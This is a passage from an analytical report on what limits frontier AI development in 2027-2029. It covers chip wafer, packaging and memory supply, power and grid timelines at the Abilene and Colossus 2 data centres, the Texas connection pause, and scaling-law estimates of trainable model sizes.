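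Amazon has also gained 3-nanometre capacity as its chip division, Annapurna, prepares more designs for production. A company like OpenAI, with its own chip but no long history as a TSMC customer, will find it harder to get a large allocation. It may be able to pay for one, as Business Standard reports that TSMC is considering charging a premium to customers who want more than their existing share, though TSMC has not confirmed this.

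### Wafers, packaging or memory

People close to the industry disagreed during 2026 about which input was scarcest. In March, Chiam and colleagues argued that wafers had become the main limit and that the CoWoS shortage was easing. They pointed out that TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it couldn't make. In July, Wei told investors that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and he described the packaging gap as bigger, apparently meaning bigger than the gap in wafers. In October he said CoWoS was still short despite large increases every year. SemiAnalysis's undated description of its data product, *Accelerator & HBM Model*, calls HBM the binding constraint for most accelerators.

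Wei knows TSMC's order book better than any outside analyst, so packaging probably was the tightest step in mid-2026. It may not remain so through 2027, because TSMC can add packaging lines faster than wafer factories, and other companies can do some of the packaging. Nobody can add much 3-nanometre or HBM capacity before 2028 beyond what is already under construction.

Comparing the inputs needed for a gigawatt of Rubin racks also suggests that wafers are the limit. Phones take 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, and these come out of the roughly 40% that AI doesn't use, so total output must be at least about a million wafers. If output stays the same in 2027 and AI gets 86% of it, the 45,000 wafers needed for a gigawatt would be about 5% of AI's supply. The gigawatt would also need about 29,000 CoWoS wafers, at ten packages per interposer wafer.

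| Input | Needed for 1 GW | Share of 2027 supply |
|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers | 45,000 | Up to 5% of AI's share |
| HBM | 0.66 exabits | 2.0% |
| CoWoS wafers | 29,000 | 1.5% |

The shares for HBM and CoWoS are so close that errors in the estimates could reverse their order. The result for wafers depends heavily on the low yield implied by Chiam and colleagues. If each wafer produced 16 Rubin packages instead of 6.4, the wafer share would fall to 2%, the same as for HBM. Wafers are still the most likely limit for Rubin and TPUs in 2027, with memory a close second. Packaging could delay deliveries in the first half of the year, before the machines TSMC ordered in 2026 are running.

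## Abilene, Colossus 2 and the Texas grid: how long power takes

A finished rack needs a building with enough electricity and cooling to run it. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, builders took about 29 months to go from clearing the land to a gigawatt of power, including cooling. xAI did the same in about 16 months at Colossus 2 in Memphis, where it generates its own electricity from gas. A company can avoid waiting for power by starting early, but it then has to design the building before it knows which racks will go into it.

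### How the two sites grew

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Crusoe is developing the site, and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date each stage. Workers began clearing land for the first two of eight buildings at the end of May 2024. Oracle started delivering GB200 racks in June 2025, and on 30 September Crusoe announced that the first phase was live.

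That phase has two buildings with 103 megawatts of IT power each, but the announcement did not confirm that both were fully running. A satellite image from late September shows the first building finished, with trucks and construction equipment still around the second. Epoch AI therefore dates the full 206 megawatts to late December. On 10 September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings, or 618 megawatts, but gave no date for the remaining two. Epoch AI estimates that those two opened around 1 November, based on the pace of the earlier buildings, bringing the site to 824 megawatts.

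Companies that call Abilene a gigawatt site are including cooling and losses, since its planned IT power is below a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives 1.4 as the usual ratio of total power to IT power for a site like this, which puts the whole facility at about 1,150 megawatts.

xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, next to a building that already stood there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes a filing by SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February 2026, that describes how the site grew. The first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and drew 210 megawatts. A second of the same size used GB300s, and a further expansion added at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 megawatts. These figures cover only the servers. With networking and other equipment, Epoch AI estimates 946 megawatts of IT power from June 2026, and it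 still gave that figure in early November. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 megawatts.

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true value for its 946-megawatt estimate is probably between about 680 and 1,320 megawatts. The next table compares the two sites at similar sizes, counting months from the start of land clearing.

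| IT power | Abilene | Months | Colossus 2 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 240 MW | December 2025 | 19 | October 2025 | 8 |
| 410 to 490 MW | May 2026 | 24 | April 2026 | 13 |
| 820 to 950 MW | November 2026 (estimate) | 29 | June 2026 | 16 |

xAI gained almost all of its lead before the first 200 megawatts, probably in part because it started with an existing building. After that, Colossus 2 added about 90 megawatts a month and Abilene about 60. SemiAnalysis gives a wider gap, six months for xAI and 15 for Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, but the result depends on when the count starts. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts from the start of vertical construction in September 2024 and gets 12 months for Abilene's first two buildings, the fastest Cleanview had measured.

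Even careful forecasts for these sites were too early. Epoch AI had predicted that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt of facility power in February 2026 and that Abilene would in July. Its current data put both sites about four months behind those dates. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that the date for Abilene's last two buildings moved from July to November after Oracle revealed in April that only 200 megawatts were operating.

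### Waiting for the grid

To take a large amount of power from the grid, a developer applies to the grid operator, which studies whether the lines and power plants can meet the extra demand at peak times. The local utility then strengthens the lines if necessary and builds a substation, where transformers lower the voltage for the site. Finally, the operator must approve switching the site on. In 2025, a large transformer took two to three years to arrive, according to rough industry figures. A developer who orders one only after the study has finished adds that time to the schedule.

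Abilene avoided much of this wait at first. The site had a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, which Epoch AI thinks was enough for the first two buildings. The rest of the site needed a new one-gigawatt substation. It was nearly finished in January 2026 and looked complete in late July, 26 months after land clearing began.

The wait can be much longer if new power plants are needed. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) says connecting a large new source of electricity to the grid takes more than five years. A data centre also has to wait that long if its region has no spare generation.

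Speculative applications also lengthen the queue. By August 2026, companies had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, for more than 474 gigawatts. Texas's record hourly demand, set that July, is 91 gigawatts, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in September ERCOT provisionally put only 66.4 gigawatts into the top tier of its first group study and excluded 302.2 gigawatts. Thomas Gleeson, the chair of the state's utility commission, had already said that much of the requested load would never come to Texas.

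### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid the queue by installing gas turbines or engines next to the data centre. This requires the machines, a gas supply and usually an air pollution permit.

xAI separated its power plant from its data centre. In July 2025 it bought a former Duke Energy plant in Southaven, Mississippi, six miles from Colossus 2. Mississippi allowed it to run turbines there for a year without a permit, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. In October the turbines looked connected and the first cluster was running. The permit for permanent generation came much later. The newsletter article *The Factory That Changed Everything* reports that Mississippi's permit board approved 41 turbines with 1.2 gigawatts of capacity on 10 March 2026.

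Besides its grid connection, Abilene has gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts. Some use a design derived from aircraft engines. Cleanview calculates from satellite images that the turbines took 13 months to build.

| Step | Time taken | Site |
|---|---|---|
| Utility builds a substation | 12 to 18 months | Usual time in Memphis |
| xAI builds its own substation | 97 days | Colossus 1, its first Memphis site |
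| From first mobile generators to a running data centre | 4 months | Colossus 1 |
| From buying an old power plant to connected turbines | 3 months | Colossus 2 |
| Building a 360 MW gas plant | 13 months | Abilene |

These times do not include the wait for equipment. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* says the three largest turbine manufacturers expect to sell about 100 gigawatts of capacity over five years, or about 20 a year for all customers worldwide. A site like Colossus 2 would need more than 5% of one year's output. The manufacturers hesitate to build more factories because they expanded for a boom in the early 2000s and nearly went bankrupt when demand collapsed.

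On-site power also has legal risks. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI, alleging that it had run 27 turbines at Southaven without the legally required air permit. Between late March and early May, xAI added 19 more, according to Gizmodo. The Decoder reports that SpaceX, in its filing, plans to spend $2.8 billion on turbines over three years and warns investors that injunctions or revoked permits could harm the AI business.

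An injunction would be particularly damaging for a site without a grid connection. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by Measured AI, reports that two of xAI's three Memphis data centres run entirely without grid power. At the usual multiplier, Colossus 2 needs about 1.3 gigawatts at peak for 946 megawatts of IT power, slightly more than the permitted turbines can supply. It would need more than two gigawatts for the 1,531 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI projects for February 2027. How quickly the site can grow therefore depends partly on how long the authorities tolerate temporary turbines.

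### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission to audit every data centre that was applying to connect, before any more could move forward. The Office of the Texas Governor (2026) said the reason was that some data centres had failed to answer an earlier survey of their water and power use. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, its first group study of large electricity users, and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on.

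Many projects escaped the pause. The exceptions listed in KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) include data centres with their own power plants and those that draw 25 to 75 megawatts, which only had to complete the survey. More than 150 proposed projects were in that size range. ERCOT applied the freeze only to data centres of 75 megawatts or more, although an early legal reading, National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), held that the order covered data centres of any size. That article also noted that about 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region and might not be affected.

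On 21 September Abbott issued a second order, which told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until ERCOT had finished. The agency handles air-pollution permits, so the order also delayed developers who planned to avoid the grid by using gas turbines, the main way around the first order. The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, after the governor's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts. Soon afterwards it gave SpaceX an air permit for a planned $24 billion data centre at Starbase, as FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports.

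The grid pause seems to have continued, with no public notice lifting it as of 28 November. By 3 December, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered its more than 250 questions, but only six had indicated they might let ERCOT publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present its findings to the commission on 17 December.

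The pause may last longer. Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that she promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws. The next regular session runs until the end of May 2027. If she keeps the pause until then, projects that were waiting for approval in August will have lost about ten months.

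Connections may also become more expensive. In November the commission's staff proposed a standard contract under which a large customer pays the full cost of the facilities that connect it to the grid.

The pause probably matters less for serving a model than for training one, which works best on a single large site. A data centre that draws just under 75 megawatts could have about 54 megawatts of IT power, enough for more than 200 Rubin racks at 250 kilowatts each. One such rack can hold a model with 30 trillion parameters, so a site of this size could serve many copies. A company would need about 19 of these sites for a gigawatt of IT power. It could also build outside Texas, which has only 15 of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers.

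### A building for racks that don't exist yet

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Nvidia introduces new racks more often than that, so developers have to design the power and cooling for chips that are planned but not yet released. In Abilene, workers started clearing land about two months after Nvidia announced the GB200 and a year before the first racks arrived.

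Starting early makes financial sense because the chips lose value much faster than the building. In the essay's figures, chips account for 60% to 70% of a data centre's cost and depreciate over three years, while the shell lasts 12 to 20. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion, the chips cost roughly $32 billion. Each month they sit unused wastes about $0.9 billion of their value, while keeping an empty building for a few months costs far less.

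The building may not suit the next rack. SpaceX's figures for its first cluster work out to 1.9 kilowatts per GB200 processor, or about 137 kilowatts for a rack of 72. Nvidia originally planned 600 kilowatts for a Kyber rack. A building like the first one at Abilene has enough power for about 690 GB200 racks but only about 170 Kyber racks. The same total power would have to reach far fewer places in the hall, with more than four times as much going to each.

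This changes the wiring. Current racks distribute electricity internally at about 54 volts. Current is power divided by voltage, so 600 kilowatts at 54 volts would require:

600,000 W ÷ 54 V ≈ 11,100 amperes

Copper conductors for such a current would take up a lot of space in the rack. Nvidia therefore planned to supply Kyber with direct current at 800 volts, which reduces the current to 750 amperes. A building designed for the older racks would need new equipment to convert and distribute the power.

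The cooling has to change as well. If water warms by 10 degrees Celsius as it passes through a rack, removing 140 kilowatts of heat takes about 3.3 litres of water a second, and removing 600 kilowatts takes about 14. Pipes, pumps and heat exchangers sized for the smaller flow can't simply be run at the larger one, and *Thoughts on the AI buildout* says racks of 500 kilowatts or more need "totally different plumbing and construction".

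Kyber's reported delay to 2028 gives developers more time to prepare such buildings. It also makes the halls now under construction more useful in the meantime, because Rubin uses the same Oberon rack as the GB200. A Rubin rack draws perhaps 200 to 250 kilowatts, so a hall may not be able to support one in every position, but the developer can leave some positions empty instead of rebuilding the hall for a new type of rack.

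### Whether power or chips set the limit

In June 2026, DIGITIMES called power the binding constraint on AI data centres. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that companies can largely solve the problem with money. It estimates that power generation makes up only about 7% of a data centre's cost, or $3.5 billion of the $50 billion for a one-gigawatt site. Paying double for power generation would add another $3.5 billion, which would be worthwhile if it brought the power forward by four months, because idle chips lose about $0.9 billion a month.

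Colossus 2 supports the argument, because xAI had its first 239 megawatts running about three months after it bought the Southaven plant. But xAI also needed a suitable site near a state border and a regulator willing to let it start without a permit, and other companies can't count on finding either. Skilled workers are scarce too. According to the essay, more than 5,000 people were working at Abilene, and labour might become the most acute shortage.

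The essay also cites a Duke University study that suggests a cheaper solution. If data centres agreed to use less power for about 22 hours a year, when the grid is busiest, American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts without new lines. A company that serves a model from several regions could move some requests elsewhere during those hours, but the other sites would need spare capacity and might be under strain at the same time.

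Evidence from the companies is mixed on whether power is the main limit. Google was short of power for its TPUs, but cloud companies told TSMC's chief executive that chips limited them more than power did. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers put Rubin racks into production in about a month, which they could do only if halls with power were ready. However, TSMC and Nvidia both sell chips and have an interest in showing that customers can use all they buy.

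The most direct way to test whether power or chip supply is the limit would be to count the chips that companies have received but not switched on. Power would be the limit if a lack of electricity regularly kept chips in storage for longer than the normal delay, which Epoch AI assumes is up to six months. If powered halls instead stood empty while their owners waited for deliveries, the limit would be chip supply.

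In satellite images from 24 March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete, as did the gas plant beside them, but a month later Oracle reported only 200 megawatts in operation for the whole site. The images alone can't show why so little was running. The buildings could have been waiting for racks, for the large substation, or for technicians to finish testing. Equipment faults may also have played a part, since Cleanview cites a report that power and cooling problems had taken the site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

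Prices could help show whether power or chips are scarcer. If power were scarcer, companies would bid up the rent for finished buildings with electricity, and unused chips would become easier to buy. A shortage of chips would have the opposite effect. The answer may vary across the industry, because even one company can have empty halls in one state and racks in storage in another.

In 2027, chips seem more likely than power to limit companies that secured their sites in 2024 or 2025. Those companies can install new racks as they arrive, and many of their buildings already have power. A company that starts clearing land in December 2026 would probably wait longer for power than for Rubin racks, unless it could rent space in someone else's building. At the pace of Abilene and Colossus 2, it would have its first 200 megawatts between August 2027 and July 2028, and a gigawatt of facility power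 between April 2028 and May 2029.

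## Training compute: how large a model can be trained for 2027 and 2028

Four ordinary Rubin racks could serve a model with 83 trillion parameters in 2027, according to Nesov's memory formula, but no company is likely to have trained such a model well by then. The model would have about 10 trillion active parameters at 8x sparsity. A cluster the size of OpenAI's Abilene site could train it on about 96 trillion tokens in three months, or about nine tokens per active parameter. Nesov estimates that the best ratio is 120. A model with about 30 trillion parameters, trained on the same cluster for the same time, would probably be better and cost less to run.

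### Three months on one cluster

Training compute is the number of operations, mostly single multiplications and additions, that the chips perform during the run. Abilene has room for about 800,000 Blackwell compute dies, and each can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. Nesov assumes that a run lasts three months, or about 7.8 million seconds, and that 40% of the dies' capacity goes into useful work:

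800,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ operations

The result also assumes that eight-bit training, which worked for DeepSeek-V3, will work for the largest models, because Blackwell is half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with eight-bit ones.

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token: two to predict the next token and four to work out how to change the weight. This gives the total compute *C* for *N* active parameters and *D* tokens:

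*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that this shortcut nearly agrees with a detailed count for sparse models, especially larger ones.

### The best number of active parameters

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the active parameters has to halve the number of tokens. To find the best balance, developers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs. They predict the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The usual form is:

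loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of having too little data. As *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out, the best *N* and the best *D* grow at the same rate only if α and β are equal. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind study known for its Chinchilla model, found that they grow at nearly the same rate, and developers took from it a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. If the ratio of tokens to active parameters is a constant *k*, the best size is:

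*N* = √(*C* / 6*k*)

Four times the compute then doubles the best number of active parameters.

Nesov bases his value of *k* on two sources. The first is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta calculated that the best model for 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would have 402 billion parameters, all used on every token, and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, about 41 per parameter. The second, for sparse models, is a set of experiments in which Abnar and colleagues varied the share of inactive experts from zero to 98%. With the same compute, sparser models had a lower loss, and the best ones had fewer active parameters and trained on more tokens. Nesov reads from their charts that 8x sparsity is worth three times the compute and needs three times as many tokens per active parameter. At 30x sparsity, both factors are six. He therefore sets *k* to 120 tokens per active parameter at 8x and 240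 at 30x.

For a cluster of Abilene's size and 8x sparsity, the formula gives:

*N* = √(6 × 10²⁷ / 720) ≈ 2.9 trillion active parameters

This model would have 23 trillion total parameters and need about 350 trillion tokens.

The experiments behind these ratios were much smaller than the 2027 run. Meta's scaling runs used at most 10²² operations, and Abnar and colleagues' runs used at most 10²¹, a six-millionth of the 2027 run. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) offers some theoretical support for extending the rule to sparse models. It recommends increasing data and active parameters together, and describes the conditions under which extra experts mainly change the scaling law's constants rather than its exponents. Under those conditions, the best ratio would depend on sparsity but change little as compute grows.

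### Too little data

Nesov assumes that a developer has at most 200 trillion tokens of unique training data, perhaps half of it text. The 2027 model would need 1.75 times as much. The developer can train on the data for more than one pass, or epoch, or use the compute for a larger model trained on fewer tokens. Nesov splits the shortage equally between the two. The square root of 1.75 is 1.32, so he assumes 1.32 epochs and 1.32 times as many active parameters. That makes 3.8 trillion active parameters and 30 trillion in total.

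A shortage of data therefore makes the best model larger and makes its size grow faster with compute. Doubling the compute multiplies the best size by 1.4 when data is plentiful, but by about 1.7 when data is short.

Nesov says experiments on repeated data only vaguely suggest his equal split. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for as many as 16 epochs. They found that each further repetition does more harm than the last, and that the harm is greater for larger models. Even so, under their law, a larger model trained for fewer epochs is better beyond a certain amount of compute. They then trained the models that the law predicted would be best. The next table compares these with an equal split, assuming 20 tokens per parameter when data is unlimited.

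| Unique tokens | Operations | Lovelace and colleagues | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 700 million parameters, 5 epochs | 820 million, 4.0 epochs |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million parameters, 5 epochs | 980 million, 3.4 epochs |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs | 1.65 billion, 4.0 epochs |

The equal split is within 40% of their recommended size in all three cases, although data is much scarcer in those cases than Nesov expects it to be in 2027 and 2028. This supports his rule more strongly than he claims. But the models tested were not sparse, so it is unclear whether overfitting in a sparse model depends on its active or its total parameters.

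Other researchers disagree about the best use of extra compute. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) recommends adding epochs before parameters, until repeating the data stops helping. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises Lovelace and colleagues for keeping training settings such as the learning rate fixed at every scale, which makes their recommendations less than optimal. Lovelace and colleagues found that much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps weights from growing large, reduced overfitting by about 70%. A developer who uses it could repeat the data more often and train a smaller model.

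### From 10 trillion to 240 trillion parameters

Nesov applies the same method to each year. Parameters and tokens in the table are in trillions.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power used for training | 300 MW | 1 GW | 3 GW |
| Operations | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Sparsity | 8 | 8 | 30 |
| Tokens needed | 160 | 350 | 900 |
| Active parameters with unlimited data | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
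| Active parameters with 200 trillion unique tokens | 1.3 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| Total parameters | 10 | 30 | 240 |
| Nesov's memory limit for Nvidia systems | 27 | 83 | 442 |

The jump in 2028 comes largely from the change in sparsity. A 2027 model with 30x sparsity would have 96 trillion parameters, too many for four Rubin racks. Nesov expected that with the Kyber rack in 2028, even a very sparse model would be well below the memory limit. He concluded that training compute, rather than serving memory, would limit model size from then on.

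Nesov's 2028 model would be 24 times as large as the 2026 one, but this overstates the improvement. With constant sparsity and enough data, a model 24 times as large would need 24², or 576, times the compute, and the 2028 model gets only 15 times as much. Nesov estimates that its higher sparsity is worth another factor of two and that repeated data cancels part of that gain, which makes the improvement equivalent to perhaps 20 times the compute.

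His conclusion about 2028 now looks doubtful for companies that depend on Nvidia, because it assumed Kyber racks with four-die packages, which Nvidia has reportedly cancelled. With two-die chips in Oberon racks, memory would still limit these companies to models of about 111 trillion parameters, less than half the size of the 2028 model.

The loss from this might be moderate. If we interpolate between Nesov's two ratios, a 2028 model with 111 trillion parameters would have a sparsity of about 13. It would perform like an ordinary model trained with 3.8 times the compute, rather than six times. A company without Kyber would therefore need about 1.6 times the training compute to match a rival with the sparser model. Abnar and colleagues also found that when the total number of parameters is fixed, the best sparsity generally falls as the training budget grows. A company with plenty of compute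 and little memory should therefore make more of its parameters active, although each token will take more compute.

Some developers already use higher sparsity than Nesov assumes for 2026 and 2027. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, uses about one in 30 of them per token. Nesov thinks this reflects a shortage of training compute rather than a better design. If he is wrong, and the largest American models also have 30x sparsity, the method gives about 30 trillion parameters for 2026. A model that size is slightly too large for two GB200 racks to serve at full speed, so memory would have been the limit all along.

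### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the total parameters, in trillions.

| Assumption | 2027 model | 2028 model |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov's values | 30 | 240 |
| Half the training compute | 18 | 140 |
| Twice as many tokens per active parameter | 26 | 200 |
| 100 trillion unique tokens | 43 | 330 |
| 400 trillion unique tokens | 23 | 170 |
| Only more epochs, no larger model | 23 | 110 |
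| Only a larger model, one epoch | 40 | 500 |

The estimate for 2027 is fairly robust, with every result between 18 and 43 trillion. The range for 2028 is wider, from 110 to 500 trillion, mainly because the data shortage is much larger and nobody knows the best response to it.

A commenter on Nesov's estimates objected to the constant ratio of tokens to parameters and recommended a newer scaling law called Farseer. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) derived the law from about 1,000 models. In Farseer, the benefit of additional data depends on model size, and the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute. On larger models and datasets than those used for the fit, including one model with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's average error was 0.5%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla form.

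Nesov replied that these experiments used at most about 3 × 10²¹ operations and that he expects the ratio of tokens to parameters to stay fairly stable. The Farseer formula also can't hold at every scale, because it has no constant term for the unpredictability of language and so its predicted loss falls almost to zero as models grow. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports the opposite trend, with fewer tokens per parameter for larger models. But the dispute has little effect on the forecast. If the best ratio is twice Nesov's, his 2028 model shrinks only from 240 to 200 trillion parameters, because the extra tokens don't exist and the developer in effect has to make up for half of them with a larger model.

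The assumption of 40% utilization may be too optimistic for very sparse models. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, confirmed that loss keeps falling as sparsity rises if operations are the only constraint. But sparser models need more memory and traffic between chips, which lowers utilization. For a cluster of four B200 servers running for five days, counting operations alone favoured a sparsity of about 67, the highest in their data, but the cluster couldn't complete the prescribed training above about 25. When they included the hardware's real speed, a lower sparsity gave a better model. Higher sparsity might be practical on a large cluster with fast racks. If the 2028 run reached 30% utilization instead of 40%, the best model would have about 190 trillion parameters.

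High sparsity seems manageable. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) describes 1,800 training runs with as few as one in 64 parameters active. The best batch size and learning rate followed scaling laws at each level of sparsity, so developers can estimate the settings for a large sparse model from small runs.

### Reinforcement learning and the size of the sites

Nesov's figures cover only pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows, which uses a growing amount of compute. If reinforcement learning took half of the three months on the same cluster, the 2027 model would have 18 trillion parameters instead of 30. But developers don't need the same cluster for both, because many separate racks can do most of the reinforcement learning. Nesov also assigns only 3 of a company's 10 gigawatts to the 2028 pretraining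 run, which leaves plenty of power for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is more certain to delay a model's release than to reduce its size. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), a report on remarks by Musk, says that the base model of Grok 4.5 had finished pretraining by May 2026. The finished model came out in July, so the later stages took about two months.

The 3-gigawatt figure is harder to justify. Epoch AI research reposted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* suggests that no data centre will be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have about 1.5 gigawatts of IT power in February 2027. A developer starting a 3-gigawatt run before the end of 2027 would probably have to link several sites. If trained on a single 1.5-gigawatt site, the 2028 model would have 140 trillion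 parameters at 30x sparsity, or 45 trillion at 8x.

Total capacity looks like less of a problem. If OpenAI kept tripling its capacity each year, it would have 17 gigawatts at the end of 2027, and Nesov assumes only 10. Still, 10 gigawatts would equal more than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of that compute.

Developers could also train for longer than three months. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but runs may stop getting longer around 2027. A six-month run on 3 gigawatts would be enough to train a model of about 400 trillion parameters, but the model would reach users at least three months later than one trained for three months.

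### What companies have trained so far

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of is Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If that growth continues, the largest run would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in mid-2026, 1.25 × 10²⁸ in mid-2027 and 6 × 10²⁸ in mid-2028. Nesov's figures are more cautious, at about half of these in 2026 and 2027 and a third in 2028, although the Grok 4 figure may include reinforcement learning, which his figures leave out.

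Companies don't always follow the trend. Each GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much compute as the previous one, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue that pattern. OpenAI instead used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5.

xAI is the clearest recent case of a company training smaller models than its hardware allowed. By June 2026, Colossus 2 had about 880,000 Blackwell compute dies, enough for nearly 7 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. In July, as IT之家 reports, Musk said that Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters and that its successor, still in training, would have 2 trillion. Both are far below the 10 trillion on Nesov's path for 2026, and xAI's cluster was already large enough for his 2027 model. Musk expected the 2-trillion-parameter model to be almost as fast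 as Grok 4.5, so serving speed may have influenced the choice. Training compute gives the size a company can justify, but the company may still prefer something smaller.

### Better methods instead of more parameters

Grok 4.5 had only half as many parameters as Grok 4, yet xAI presented it as its smartest model. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered the larger GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Better data, training methods and reinforcement learning can evidently make up for a large difference in size.

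A developer whose methods need only a third of the compute for the same result could match the 2027 model with 2 × 10²⁷ operations. By Nesov's formula, a model trained with that much compute needs exactly 200 trillion tokens, so there is no shortage of data, and its best size is about 13 trillion parameters instead of 30. A single GB200 rack can hold this model with half the rack's memory free for caches. With such a lead in methods, OpenAI could compete before it had enough newer racks.

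Improvements that come from higher sparsity save training compute but increase total parameters, so they make the memory problem worse. Abnar and colleagues also found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss, possibly because they do less computation per token. Writing out longer reasoning may compensate, but it uses more tokens per answer.

Better methods also stop making up for a smaller model once competitors adopt them. If Google had the same methods and enough TPUs, it could apply them to a 30-trillion-parameter model and be ahead again. OpenAI would have to keep any lead in methods until it had enough racks for a model of that size.

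## Combining the constraints: a calendar for 2027 and 2029

A company with enough of Google's TPUs could have a 30-trillion-parameter flagship between June and September 2027. A company that buys only from Nvidia could have one between February and July 2028, or in 2029 if its users need far more hardware than OpenAI's did. Training a 240-trillion-parameter model takes until about June 2028, and Nvidia's customers may have to wait until 2030 to serve it at full speed.

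### What arrived last

In each case, suppliers delivered the system over many months, and a company with many users couldn't change its flagship model until most of its order had arrived. One late part could keep finished parts from being used, as the midplane does for Kyber. Contracts signed a year or more earlier largely determined who received scarce parts.

Nvidia also has to divide its supply among its own products. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* reports a leaker's claim that Rubin-based graphics cards for gamers will not arrive until at least 2028, and suggests that Nvidia is using its wafers and memory for data centres first. Nvidia did not comment.

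The cases differ in which input came last and in how much money could do about it.

| Case | Last input to arrive | What more money could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 in early 2025 | Racks with enough fast memory | Users could pay 15 to 30 times as much per token, but OpenAI had few such racks to use |
| OpenAI's GB200 fleet | Most of the racks | Little, because factories were at their limit |
| Anthropic's Ironwood chips | Buildings with power | Google guaranteed rents, which opened up former cryptocurrency sites |
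| Kyber | A working midplane | Probably little until manufacturers solve the problem |
| HBM and 3-nanometre wafers | New factories | Deposits secure a share, but add little output before 2029 |
| Colossus 2 | Power | xAI bought an old power plant and installed turbines, and had a gigawatt in 16 months |

Money helped most when a buyer could take over something that already existed, such as a power plant or a building, and much less when total production had to grow. A company can still outbid others for chips already running. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) quotes Nvidia's interim chief executive as saying that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction. These prices show that working capacity is scarce, but they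 include both the chip and its power, so they don't show which is scarcer.

### The steps of the calendar

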